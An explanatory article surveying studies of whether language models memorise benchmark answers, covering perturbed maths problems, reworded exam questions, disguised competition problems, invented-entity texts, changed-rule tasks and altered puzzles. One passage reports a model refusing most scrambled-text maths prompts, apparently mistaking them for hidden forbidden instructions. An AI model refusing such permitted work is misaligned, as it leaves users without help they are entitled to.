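When testing the reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues avoided the versions that were already widely known. They replaced the siblings with friends. Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends, all of them are friends with each other, and the model must work out how many female friends one of the men has. They also wrote a harder problem about cousins and another about two overlapping circles of colleagues. Averaged over these three problems, the larger reasoning models mostly scored between 30% and 60%, while the largest models without reasoning training scored well below 20%.

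The reasoning models' scores still varied widely, and their scores on harder mathematics did not predict how well they did on these problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on the problem about friends, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did much better, averaging above 70% over the three problems with little variation, though o1-preview ranged from below 60% to above 80% on the problem about circles of colleagues.

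Most of the models in the study came out by January 2025, so the results are older than the date of the journal version suggests. Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety in their problems as the main limitation. Every problem depends on the same step, counting Alice from somebody else's point of view, so a model could have a particular weakness there and be more reliable on other problems.

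### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, applied the idea to a wider range of problems. The researchers took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of primary-school mathematics, turned each into a template and filled it in 50 times, which gave 50 new sets of 100 questions. For every model they tested except GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the new sets differed significantly from accuracy on the originals. For years, people cited the drops in accuracy as evidence that language models reproduce memorised solutions to familiar exercises.

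Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, objected to the statistical test used in *GSM-Symbolic*. It was a one-sample test, which treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact and checks only whether the 50 new scores differ from it. Ivanova and colleagues argue that a two-sample test would be more suitable, because the study compares two sets of data.

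An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model scores 92% on the 100 originals and averages 89% over the 50 new sets. If its errors are independent, the average over 5,000 new questions has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 5,000), about 0.44 points. The fall of 3 points is nearly seven times as large, so it looks overwhelming. But the score on the originals has an error of its own, √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100), or 2.7 points. Combining the two gives

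√(2.7² + 0.44²) = 2.7 points,

and the fall is only 1.1 times as large as that, which luck could easily produce. However many new questions the researchers generate, there are still only 100 originals. (A test that matched each original with its own variations could be more precise.)

A later edition of *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges the objection but argues that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main claim. That would be fair if the falls were large, but when they are a few points, the claim depends on whether they are statistically significant.

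The variations may also be harder than the originals. A template for adding two shopping bills needs the same method whether the bills are 12 and 15 dollars or 487 and 695, but a model has more chances to make a mistake with the larger numbers, whether or not it remembers the original. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes a way to test both objections. The paper first checks, for each language model separately, whether the new versions have a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Where they do, it tries four other prompts, two in ordinary language and two in code, to see whether the effect disappears. It then estimates the effect of larger numbers and checks whether any fall in accuracy remains after accounting for it. If none remains, the fall came from harder arithmetic and is not evidence of memorisation.

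*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tests the frontier models of 2026 on the templates and treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. It concludes that these models handle elementary arithmetic robustly, which it distinguishes from advanced mathematics or formal reasoning.

It also calculates its margins of error more carefully. It uses 1,000 questions, ten from each of the 100 templates, but a model that misunderstands a problem may get all ten versions wrong, so they are not independent tests. The analysis therefore repeatedly draws whole templates at random and measures how much the score varies. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.7 points. If a model always got all ten versions of a template right or all ten wrong, there would in effect be only 100 questions, and the standard error would be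 2.2 points.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 problems and kept their numbers and answers fixed. It reworded the problems, added spelling mistakes, altered the layout and inserted irrelevant sentences, each at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks removed changes that affected the meaning. The stronger of the four models tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, still performed well when the wording, spelling or layout changed. Irrelevant sentences still caused errors in GPT-4o-mini, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

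All four models did badly when Golsefid added instructions that contradicted the task or based a question on an impossible premise. Given an impossible premise, they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. These changes alter the problem as well as its wording. They test whose instructions a model follows and whether it notices that a question has no answer, so failing either test is weak evidence of whether the model memorised GSM8K.

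### Rewording exam questions

Factual questions give a model more to remember than arithmetic does. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has been on the web for years. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 of its questions in two ways. The paraphrase changed only the wording. The indirect version also described the people or things in the question without naming them, as one might write "the playwright who wrote *Hamlet*" for Shakespeare. The correct option stayed the same in both versions.

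| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The two models with the highest scores on the originals, Llama and Qwen, lost the most, almost 15 points each on the indirect versions. Part of their lead could have come from familiarity with the exact wording, or the rewriting could have introduced mistakes, since a model that knows more answers has more to lose when a question becomes unclear. Reddy and Karmakar mention no human check of GPT-4o's versions. The indirect versions also require an extra step, because the model has to identify Shakespeare before it can answer a question about him.

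Some of the figures are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, yet it scored 29% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another of the study's experiments, the models had to restore a word missing from a question. The others succeeded at least half the time, but DeepSeek-R1 failed all 513 attempts. A fault in reading its replies seems a more likely explanation than the special form of memory that Reddy and Karmakar propose. The averages are also inconsistent. Accuracy on the originals is 61.5% when Reddy and Karmakar average by model and 66.0% when they average by subject, so the average fall to the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

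Reddy and Karmakar's study suggests that wording affects these models' scores on MMLU, but it can't show how much of the effect is due to memory. They argue that contamination caused the falls, because law and ethics fell most, by 19.8 points each, and a web search had found many questions online from two related subjects, accounting and philosophy. But the law and ethics questions they reworded came from professional law and moral scenarios, which are not among the 15 subjects for which the search found the most questions.

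A tester can also keep the question the same and change the options, for example by replacing the right option in a medical exam question with "none of the other answers". A model that has learned to match the description of a patient with a particular drug may then choose the most familiar drug left on the list, while a model that works out the treatment should reject all the remaining drugs.

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" makes a question harder for anyone. A doctor who has never seen the exam can often recognise the right drug at once, without a firm opinion about the others. To choose "none of the other answers", she has to rule out every one of them, and in medicine a second-best treatment is often defensible, so her score would fall too. To attribute a model's lower score to memory, a tester would have to show that the score fell by more than doctors'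 scores did, or by more than the model's own score fell on newly written questions with the same change.

### Disguising the text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems without changing the mathematics. Instead of having a model rewrite the problems, they used 13 fixed rules that a program can reverse exactly. One rule inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another replaces words with their opposites and supplies a list for translating them back. Other rules reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems word by word or letter by letter, or write the text into a grid along a winding path. The prompt describes the rule and asks the model to recover the problem before solving it, except with "not not", which needs no explanation.

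The results differed sharply among the eight models. Averaged over all the disguises, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the extended-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's small Nemotron-7B. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, and Golikov and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer. They suspect that its safety training leads it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. The score alone would therefore make Claude look like one of the weakest models at mathematics in the test.

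The drops in the open-weight models' scores are better evidence of trouble reading the disguised text than of memorised answers. All the models did relatively well when the disguise replaced or inserted words. They did worst when it broke words into letters, and some scored zero. Scrambling the letters breaks up the usual tokens, so the model receives unfamiliar fragments. The path of the text through the grid also affected scores. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text wound from side to side and 65% when it wound up and down, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%.

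The models also had to fit the decoding and the solution into 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted an answer that ran out of space as wrong. Some failures may therefore come from the token limit.

Success doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 worked out the answers, either. Once a model has decoded the text, it has the original problem and can recite the answer if it has memorised it. The result shows only that GPT-5.4's high score on these problems doesn't depend on seeing them in their usual form.

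### Inventing the people and places

Replacing real names with invented ones removes more of what a model could recognise. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They wrote 12 questions about each text and made ten fictitious versions in which every person, place, company, date and number was different. Some questions only require finding a fact in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference.

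Careless replacement could spoil such a test, so the researchers set rules for each text. If an accident has fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people corrected them. They changed almost half of the questions and answers, which is a reason to be wary of studies that use a model's rewriting without checking it.

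All nine models in the study did worse on the fictitious texts. On the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, a statistically significant drop for every model. The paper's headline figure of 15.7% is the worst case, the small Olmo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions. Across all question types, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. It lost only 3.4 points, but its error rate rose by a factor of almost 1.8.

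Extended reasoning did not close the gap. The version of Olmo 3 7B that reasons before answering was 15.0 points more accurate than the ordinary version on the factual reasoning questions, but only 12.6 points more accurate on the fictitious ones. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between factual and fictitious questions remained at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether the models were giving the answers that were correct for the real articles. Among the wrong answers to reasoning questions on the fictitious texts, only 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model, matched the original factual answer. The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors.

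That is right about the errors, but it doesn't show how the models answered the questions about the real texts. Suppose a model has stored the year of the first Moon landing and uses it without reading the article. When the text instead describes an invented space programme with an invented name, nothing in it prompts the model to give the old year. Without that shortcut, the model sometimes makes a different mistake. A rate of 1.0% to 3.2% is therefore compatible with a good deal of recall on the real texts.

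Replacing only some of the names in a text is a better test for memorised answers than replacing all of them, because enough of the original remains to prompt those answers. When the researchers tried this, accuracy was lower with about half the names and numbers replaced than with all of them replaced. A familiar programme with an unfamiliar date seems to cause more errors than a wholly unfamiliar programme, which suggests that memorised facts interfere with using the text.

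Unfamiliar names may also make a text harder to process in general. All nine models lost accuracy even on questions that only ask for a fact stated in the text, though not always significantly. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4 deciphered improbable sentences less accurately than probable ones. But on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, accuracy fell significantly for only three of the nine models. If invented names merely made the texts harder to follow, accuracy should have fallen on these questions as well. However, the two groups contain different questions, so the comparison isn't decisive.

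### Disguising a whole language

Linguistics olympiad problems are meant to be solvable without knowledge of the language. Contestants typically get some sentences in, say, Welsh with their English translations, and have to work out the grammar and translate a new sentence. The problem doesn't test this skill if the contestant already speaks Welsh, and large language models can often already translate some Welsh.

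Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, solved this by disguising the languages in 82 problems from the United Kingdom's olympiad. They swapped letters and groups of letters using rules that experts wrote for each problem. The rules must preserve what the solution depends on. The Turkish ending for "without", for example, is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. Swapping vowels at random would break up these pairs and perhaps make the problem unsolvable, so the rules may only swap one whole pair for another. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still led to the answers.

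The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised ones, where no model exceeded 48%. Thinking mode, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before answering, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the disguised problems from 30% to 44%.

To check that the disguise blocked prior knowledge, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions but only 2% of the disguised ones. It guessed some of the 8%, but in other cases it translated the sentence into correct Welsh.

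They also tested how much harder the strange spelling makes the problems for people. They randomly gave 172 participants either an original or a disguised problem, and performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised ones. So part of the models' drop may be unrelated to prior knowledge. The six problems in this trial were relatively easy, so the human figure can't be subtracted from the models' 11-point drop.

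The researchers also used the 2025 olympiad problems before they were published, when no model could have seen them. Scores still fell when the researchers disguised the languages. A fall alone can't show whether a model had seen the original problem or knew something about the language. Here the models couldn't have seen the problems, so they did better on the originals at least partly because they knew something about the languages.

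### Why strong models pass some of these tests and not others

The strongest models of 2026 can handle new numbers in primary-school problems and most ways of disguising competition problems, but they still lose accuracy when invented content replaces real people, places or languages. This is probably because their general knowledge helps more with the original versions of those tasks. Knowing about the world is little help in adding up Anna's apples, so changing Anna to Tomasz doesn't make the problem harder. Knowledge of the Apollo programme helps with a text about it, and knowledge of Welsh helps even more with a puzzle about Welsh.

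The tests don't isolate this factor, because they also differ in subject, difficulty and the models they include. If the explanation is right, though, a model can score lower on invented content without having memorised the test. Its score on familiar content would still overestimate how well it handles unfamiliar content of the same form. The model's knowledge of Welsh helps somebody who needs Welsh translated, but somebody who wants to know how well it would analyse an undocumented language should use the score on the disguised problems.

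The results also differ too much between models to support a general statement about language models. Nemotron-7B's performance collapsed on the disguised competition problems, but GPT-5.4's did not.

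## A familiar task under a changed rule

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. A tester can instead change a rule that people take for granted, such as counting in tens, and keep the rest of the task the same. This is a changed-rule task, though most papers call it a counterfactual task. The new rule changes the right answers to a whole class of questions, so even a very large store of memorised answers is little help, while a model with a general method only has to adjust one part of it.

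### A sum in base 9

Ordinary numbers are in base 10, where the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and the digits only go up to 8. Therefore, 27 + 35 has a different answer in each base.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits: 7 + 5 is twelve | One ten and two: write 2, carry 1 | One nine and three: write 3, carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits and the carry: 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 | 6 |
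| Answer | 62 | 63 |

Converting to base 10 confirms the result. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 35 means 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. Their sum is 57, which is 6 × 9 + 3, or 63 in base 9.

A model that answers 62 has probably followed the usual rule. A model that answers 57 seems to have converted both numbers and added them correctly, but forgotten to convert back. An answer of 53 suggests that it forgot the carry. The tester also has to pick sums that have different answers in the two bases. 21 + 35 is 56 in both, so a correct answer wouldn't show which rule the model used.

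### Eleven tasks in two versions

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tasks with changed rules and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of rules. Ordinary benchmarks vary x under the usual w, whereas this study changes w. A model that has learned a general version of the task should be about as accurate under the changed rules as under the usual ones.

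A model might fail simply because it overlooked or misunderstood the new rule. To test for this, the researchers wrote a comprehension check for each task, an easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. For example, 20 comes after 18 because base 9 has no digit 9. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent and gives a range where the researchers tried several changed rules. For addition, it shows only base 9. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before answering in every task except writing programs.

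| Task | Usual rule → changed rule | Usual | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 → base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Items in a list count from 0 → from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | The same change | 82.5 | 40.5 | The same check |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order → five other orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
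| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense → contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | Usual compass directions → swapped, turned or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright → upside down or turned | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
| Finding finger positions for guitar chords | Standard tuning → one or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
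| Naming a note in a famous melody | C major → other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual set-up → knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Usual rule for the number of symbols → its reverse | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell by almost 60 points in base 9. Its check score of 90% makes it unlikely that misunderstanding the rule caused the whole fall. However, a model that ignored the new rule would still score 50% on the check, because half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 0, and 21 follows 20 in either base. Claude and PaLM-2 scored about that (47.5% and 53.5%). They got less than 1% of the base-9 additions right, but this may only mean that they didn't understand the rule.

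GPT-4's overall score of 90% could mean it got as little as 80% on the half of the questions where the bases differ. A two-digit sum needs at most two carries. If GPT-4 handled each carry correctly 80% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would get at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the sums right. It actually got 38.6%, well below that, so it also had trouble applying a rule it mostly understood.

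In the chess test, by contrast, GPT-4 always located the swapped pieces correctly, but its judgements of the openings were hardly better than chance. Wu and colleagues had chosen openings that were each legal under exactly one of the two set-ups. If GPT-4 had kept to the usual set-up, every judgement that was right under it would have been wrong under the new one, and it would have scored about 12%. Its score of 53.6% looks more like guessing, or confusion between the two set-ups, than like consistent use of the usual one.

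In the card game SET, each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols. Three cards form a set if, for each of these features, they are all the same or all different. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the three cards must have the same number of symbols. GPT-4 was given twelve cards, told two that belonged to a set, and asked to find the third. It was always right under the usual rule and right 61% of the time under the new one. A random choice from the other ten cards would be right 10% of the time, so GPT-4 kept a good part of its skill.

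### What GPT-4 could still do

On most of the tasks, the models still did better than guessing under the changed rule, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of some general ability. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. The researchers conclude that ordinary benchmarks remain useful, and that one model can both reason and recite.

Accuracy also depended on how common the changed rule was. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Among the guitar tunings, it did best with drop D, a popular alternative. When north and south changed places, it located all three objects correctly in 71% of the rooms, perhaps because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software. When the directions turned by 180 degrees, it located all three in only 9%,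 compared with about 17% for random placement.

Wu and colleagues see another sign of memorisation in GPT-4's results on longer sums. When the numbers went from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that a memorised answer doesn't become harder to give when the sum is longer. But a model is unlikely to have seen most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. An unreliable method of working out the answer would also produce the steep fall in base 9. If a four-digit sum is like two two-digit sums that must both be right, the expected accuracy is 0.386 × 0.386, or 14.9%, which is close to GPT-4's 14.6%.

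Worked examples helped GPT-4 a great deal with adding in base 9. It got 48.1% of two-digit sums right after one example with its steps written out, 79.7% after four examples, and 88.4% after sixteen. The model could therefore add in base 9, although it didn't reliably find the procedure from the rule alone. The researchers emphasise that its score after sixteen examples was still below the 99.9% it got in base 10, and that the gains were levelling off.

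They also caution that some scores may drop because the changed task is harder. To name a note in an unusual key, for example, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Other scores may overstate the models' ability. If a logic problem replaces dogs with headphones to make its premises absurd, a model could put the dogs back and solve the problem it knows. The researchers conclude that the models have some abstract skill but often rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

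### Scrambling the alphabet

A similar set of experiments with human participants led to a dispute about analogies. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave problems of this kind to GPT-3 and 57 students in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, without seeing any solved examples first. The researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning one it hadn't been specifically trained to have.

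Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have been trained on similar ones. They gave it a scrambled alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a h, and widened the step from one letter to two. In this alphabet, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b is two places after k. By the same rule, t n j r becomes t n j a. A model that moved two places in the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j t, and one that moved one place in the scrambled alphabet would answer t n j q.

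With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Hodel and West point out that neither of these requires the solver to produce a new letter from the alphabet. The 121 students who tried the changed problems did about as well as on the originals. Webb had predicted that the changes would make the problems much harder for people too.

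Hodel and West say they used the students to confirm that the problems were reasonable. They also say that whether a model does better or worse than people is not evidence for or against its ability to reason. Adults would do better than children on such problems, but that wouldn't show that children can't reason.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test on 263 people and three GPT models, up to GPT-4. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On simple problems, people still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On more complicated problems, people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. As a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models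 mostly answered correctly.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the scrambled alphabet tests more than analogy. To work out that b is two places after k, a model has to find the letters' positions in an unfamiliar list, which means counting, and language models are known to count badly. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but with code its results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

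The "human level" that GPT-4 with code reached was not very high, at 70 of 120 problems, or 58%. With so few problems, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people. Some of the errors were defensible. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the scrambled alphabet, but a solver could also read the change as swapping the second and fourth letters. According to Webb and colleagues, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule of this kind. The figure for people in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data was 39%.

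They also checked whether Hodel and West's published problems could have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 did almost as well as before with a newly scrambled alphabet, so familiarity with those particular problems doesn't explain its success.

It is less clear whether counting was the whole difficulty. The version of GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length, so its improvement could come partly from the written reasoning. The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten problems that required extending a sequence by two places. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in only one of them, which was also the only one it got right.

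One of Lewis and Mitchell's results is hard to explain as a failure to count. They also tested digit matrices, which are grids of digits with one entry missing. Webb and colleagues invented this task and cite it as one that no model could have seen. Moving the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position greatly reduced the models' accuracy but left people's unchanged. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on people or models. Finding a missing entry elsewhere in the grid doesn't require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, though it may require working backwards.

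The critics showed that people's success with the ordinary alphabet largely carried over to a scrambled one, while the models' success did not. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find and apply the relation between two strings when it had a reliable way to look up positions, so the failure was not a general inability to draw analogies. These findings are compatible because a model can produce m after l from memory in the ordinary alphabet, and much of its success there may depend on that. The scrambled alphabet removes this help without changing the analogy.

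### Newer models

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on simple calculations under nine changed rules. One rule swaps the meanings of the plus and multiplication signs. Others exchange two digits, reverse the digits of every number or make every result negative. A program generates new problems for each test, so a model can't memorise them in advance.

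The researchers stated the rule, gave solved examples from which the model had to infer it, or did both. They prompted all four models in the table to reason step by step, but only GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-nano, ran in thinking mode. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Rule only | 512 examples only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
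| GPT-5-nano | 83.5 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |

GPT-5 scored 19.8% when given neither a rule nor any examples. The ordinary answer happens to be right on roughly that share of problems, so a model that ignored the change would score about the same.

GPT-5 was much better than the others at working out a rule from examples, but only two points ahead of Qwen2.5 72B when given the rule alone. One reason may be that some of the rules are unclear. For a change of base, the only instruction is that the numeral system is now base 8. The benchmark's answer to 123 + 10 is 205, which is the ordinary total of 133 written in base 8. But someone who reads 123 and 10 as base-8 numbers, as in the base-9 sum above, gets 133, which would be marked as a return to ordinary arithmetic. Examples make the intended reading clear, which may explain part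 of the 12.7 points that GPT-5 gained from them. Its score of 96.4% with examples is probably the fairer measure of how well it applies a changed rule that it has understood.

O'Brien and colleagues also sorted the errors of Qwen2.5 72B into ordinary answers, which followed the usual rule, and new mistakes. When the model had to infer the changed rule, more examples generally led to fewer ordinary answers and more right ones, but also to more failed attempts at applying the new rule. When digits were exchanged or reversed, ordinary answers stayed common even after 512 examples.

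Training on changed rules did not produce a general skill at inferring them. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on eight of the nine rules and tested it on the one left out. The model improved by 31.3 points when the left-out rule was to make the result negative, but on the other rules it mostly stayed about the same or got worse.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) applies the idea to whole mathematics problems. It replaces the main mathematical rule in a problem with a false one and counts an answer as right only if the model uses the false rule consistently. The paper reports a collapse in performance for two small Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so even a perfect solver would lose some points to faulty questions.

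### Does thinking or a tool close the gap?

Written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%, so it didn't close the gap on its own. GPT-5 comes much closer to closing it, at least when it has both the rule and examples. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 without thinking mode, so their results can't separate the effect of extended reasoning from that of a better underlying model.

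They also gave the models no tools. Webb and colleagues' experiment suggests that tools can help a lot, and they should make base-9 addition easy, since a few lines of code can convert the numbers, add them and convert the result back. A right answer would then show that the model could turn the rule into a correct program, but not that it could do the carrying itself. A tester who wants to know whether a model can be relied on at work should allow the tools it will have there, but she has to remove them to find out whether its own arithmetic depends on base 10.

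### Unfamiliar rules are harder for people too

The main objection to changed-rule tasks is that people would also do worse on them. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes, but nobody concludes that they only recite memorised answers in ordinary addition. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse with little time. They expect that people could adapt with enough time, but they didn't test this. O'Brien and colleagues have no human results either, partly because it's hard to set a fair time limit for people who have to read hundreds of examples.

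The comprehension check answers only part of this objection. It can show that a model knows the new rule, but applying the rule several times in a row while suppressing a habit is harder than applying it once. Somebody can know that 20 follows 18 in base 9 and still add as if in base 10 out of habit. A high check score with a low task score therefore rules out simple misunderstanding, but leaves open whether the model lacks a general method or has one that it applies unreliably.

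Human results on the same problems are a better control, but they vary. Hodel and West's students did about as well with the scrambled alphabet and wider steps as with the original problems. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people did significantly worse when the step was two letters instead of one. A model's accuracy could therefore drop on those problems at least partly because they are harder, and only the drop beyond that seen in people needs further explanation.

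GPT-4 was almost twice as accurate in base 16 as in base 9, which is evidence that the difficulty of the arithmetic is not the full explanation. Base 16 should be harder, because it has sixteen digits, six of them written as letters, and so has far more single-digit sums to learn. Familiarity explains the result better. It would probably affect people too, since a programmer who works with base 16 every day may find it easier than base 9.

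## Well-known puzzles altered so that the known answer is wrong

In a popular brainteaser, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if it's closed and closing it if it's open), and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. If only the first two people walk past, 50 lockers stay open, but Google's Gemini still answered 10. Malek, Ge and colleagues gave their puzzle writers this pair as an example of how to alter a familiar puzzle so that its known answer becomes wrong (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

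This kind of variation is especially informative because the altered puzzle is often easier than the original. A model that can work out the full locker puzzle should have no trouble with two people. Sums in base 9 and analogies in a scrambled alphabet, by contrast, may be harder than the familiar versions, so a lower score on them can reflect difficulty as well as memory. The wrong answer is also often recognisable as the answer to the original puzzle. For example, 10 is the answer to the original locker puzzle, but nothing in the version with two people and 100 lockers leads to it.

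In another of Malek and colleagues' pairs, someone takes socks from a dark drawer containing ten pairs of green socks, ten of black and eleven of blue. Four socks guarantee a matching pair, because there are only three colours. In the altered version all the socks are green, so two are enough. Fascendini and colleagues use a riddle about three doors that lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion hasn't eaten in three days.

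Altering a puzzle doesn't always make it easier, though, and sometimes a careless reader could get the old answer from the new question without remembering the original. The best-known early study has both problems.

### Stories about mistaken beliefs

"Theory of mind" is the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. In a common test of it, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets and has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. In early 2023, Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as nine-year-olds on written tests of this kind.

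Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back without knowing this, so he should think the cat is still in the basket. Ullman made four changes to each story, each meant to make the old answer wrong, and recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to that answer.

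| Story | Change | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room | 97% |
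| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | The question is where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average score. If a machine gets 100 products like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be odd to say that it has mastered 99% of multiplication. The failure suggests that it never learned a general method. He concludes that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind.

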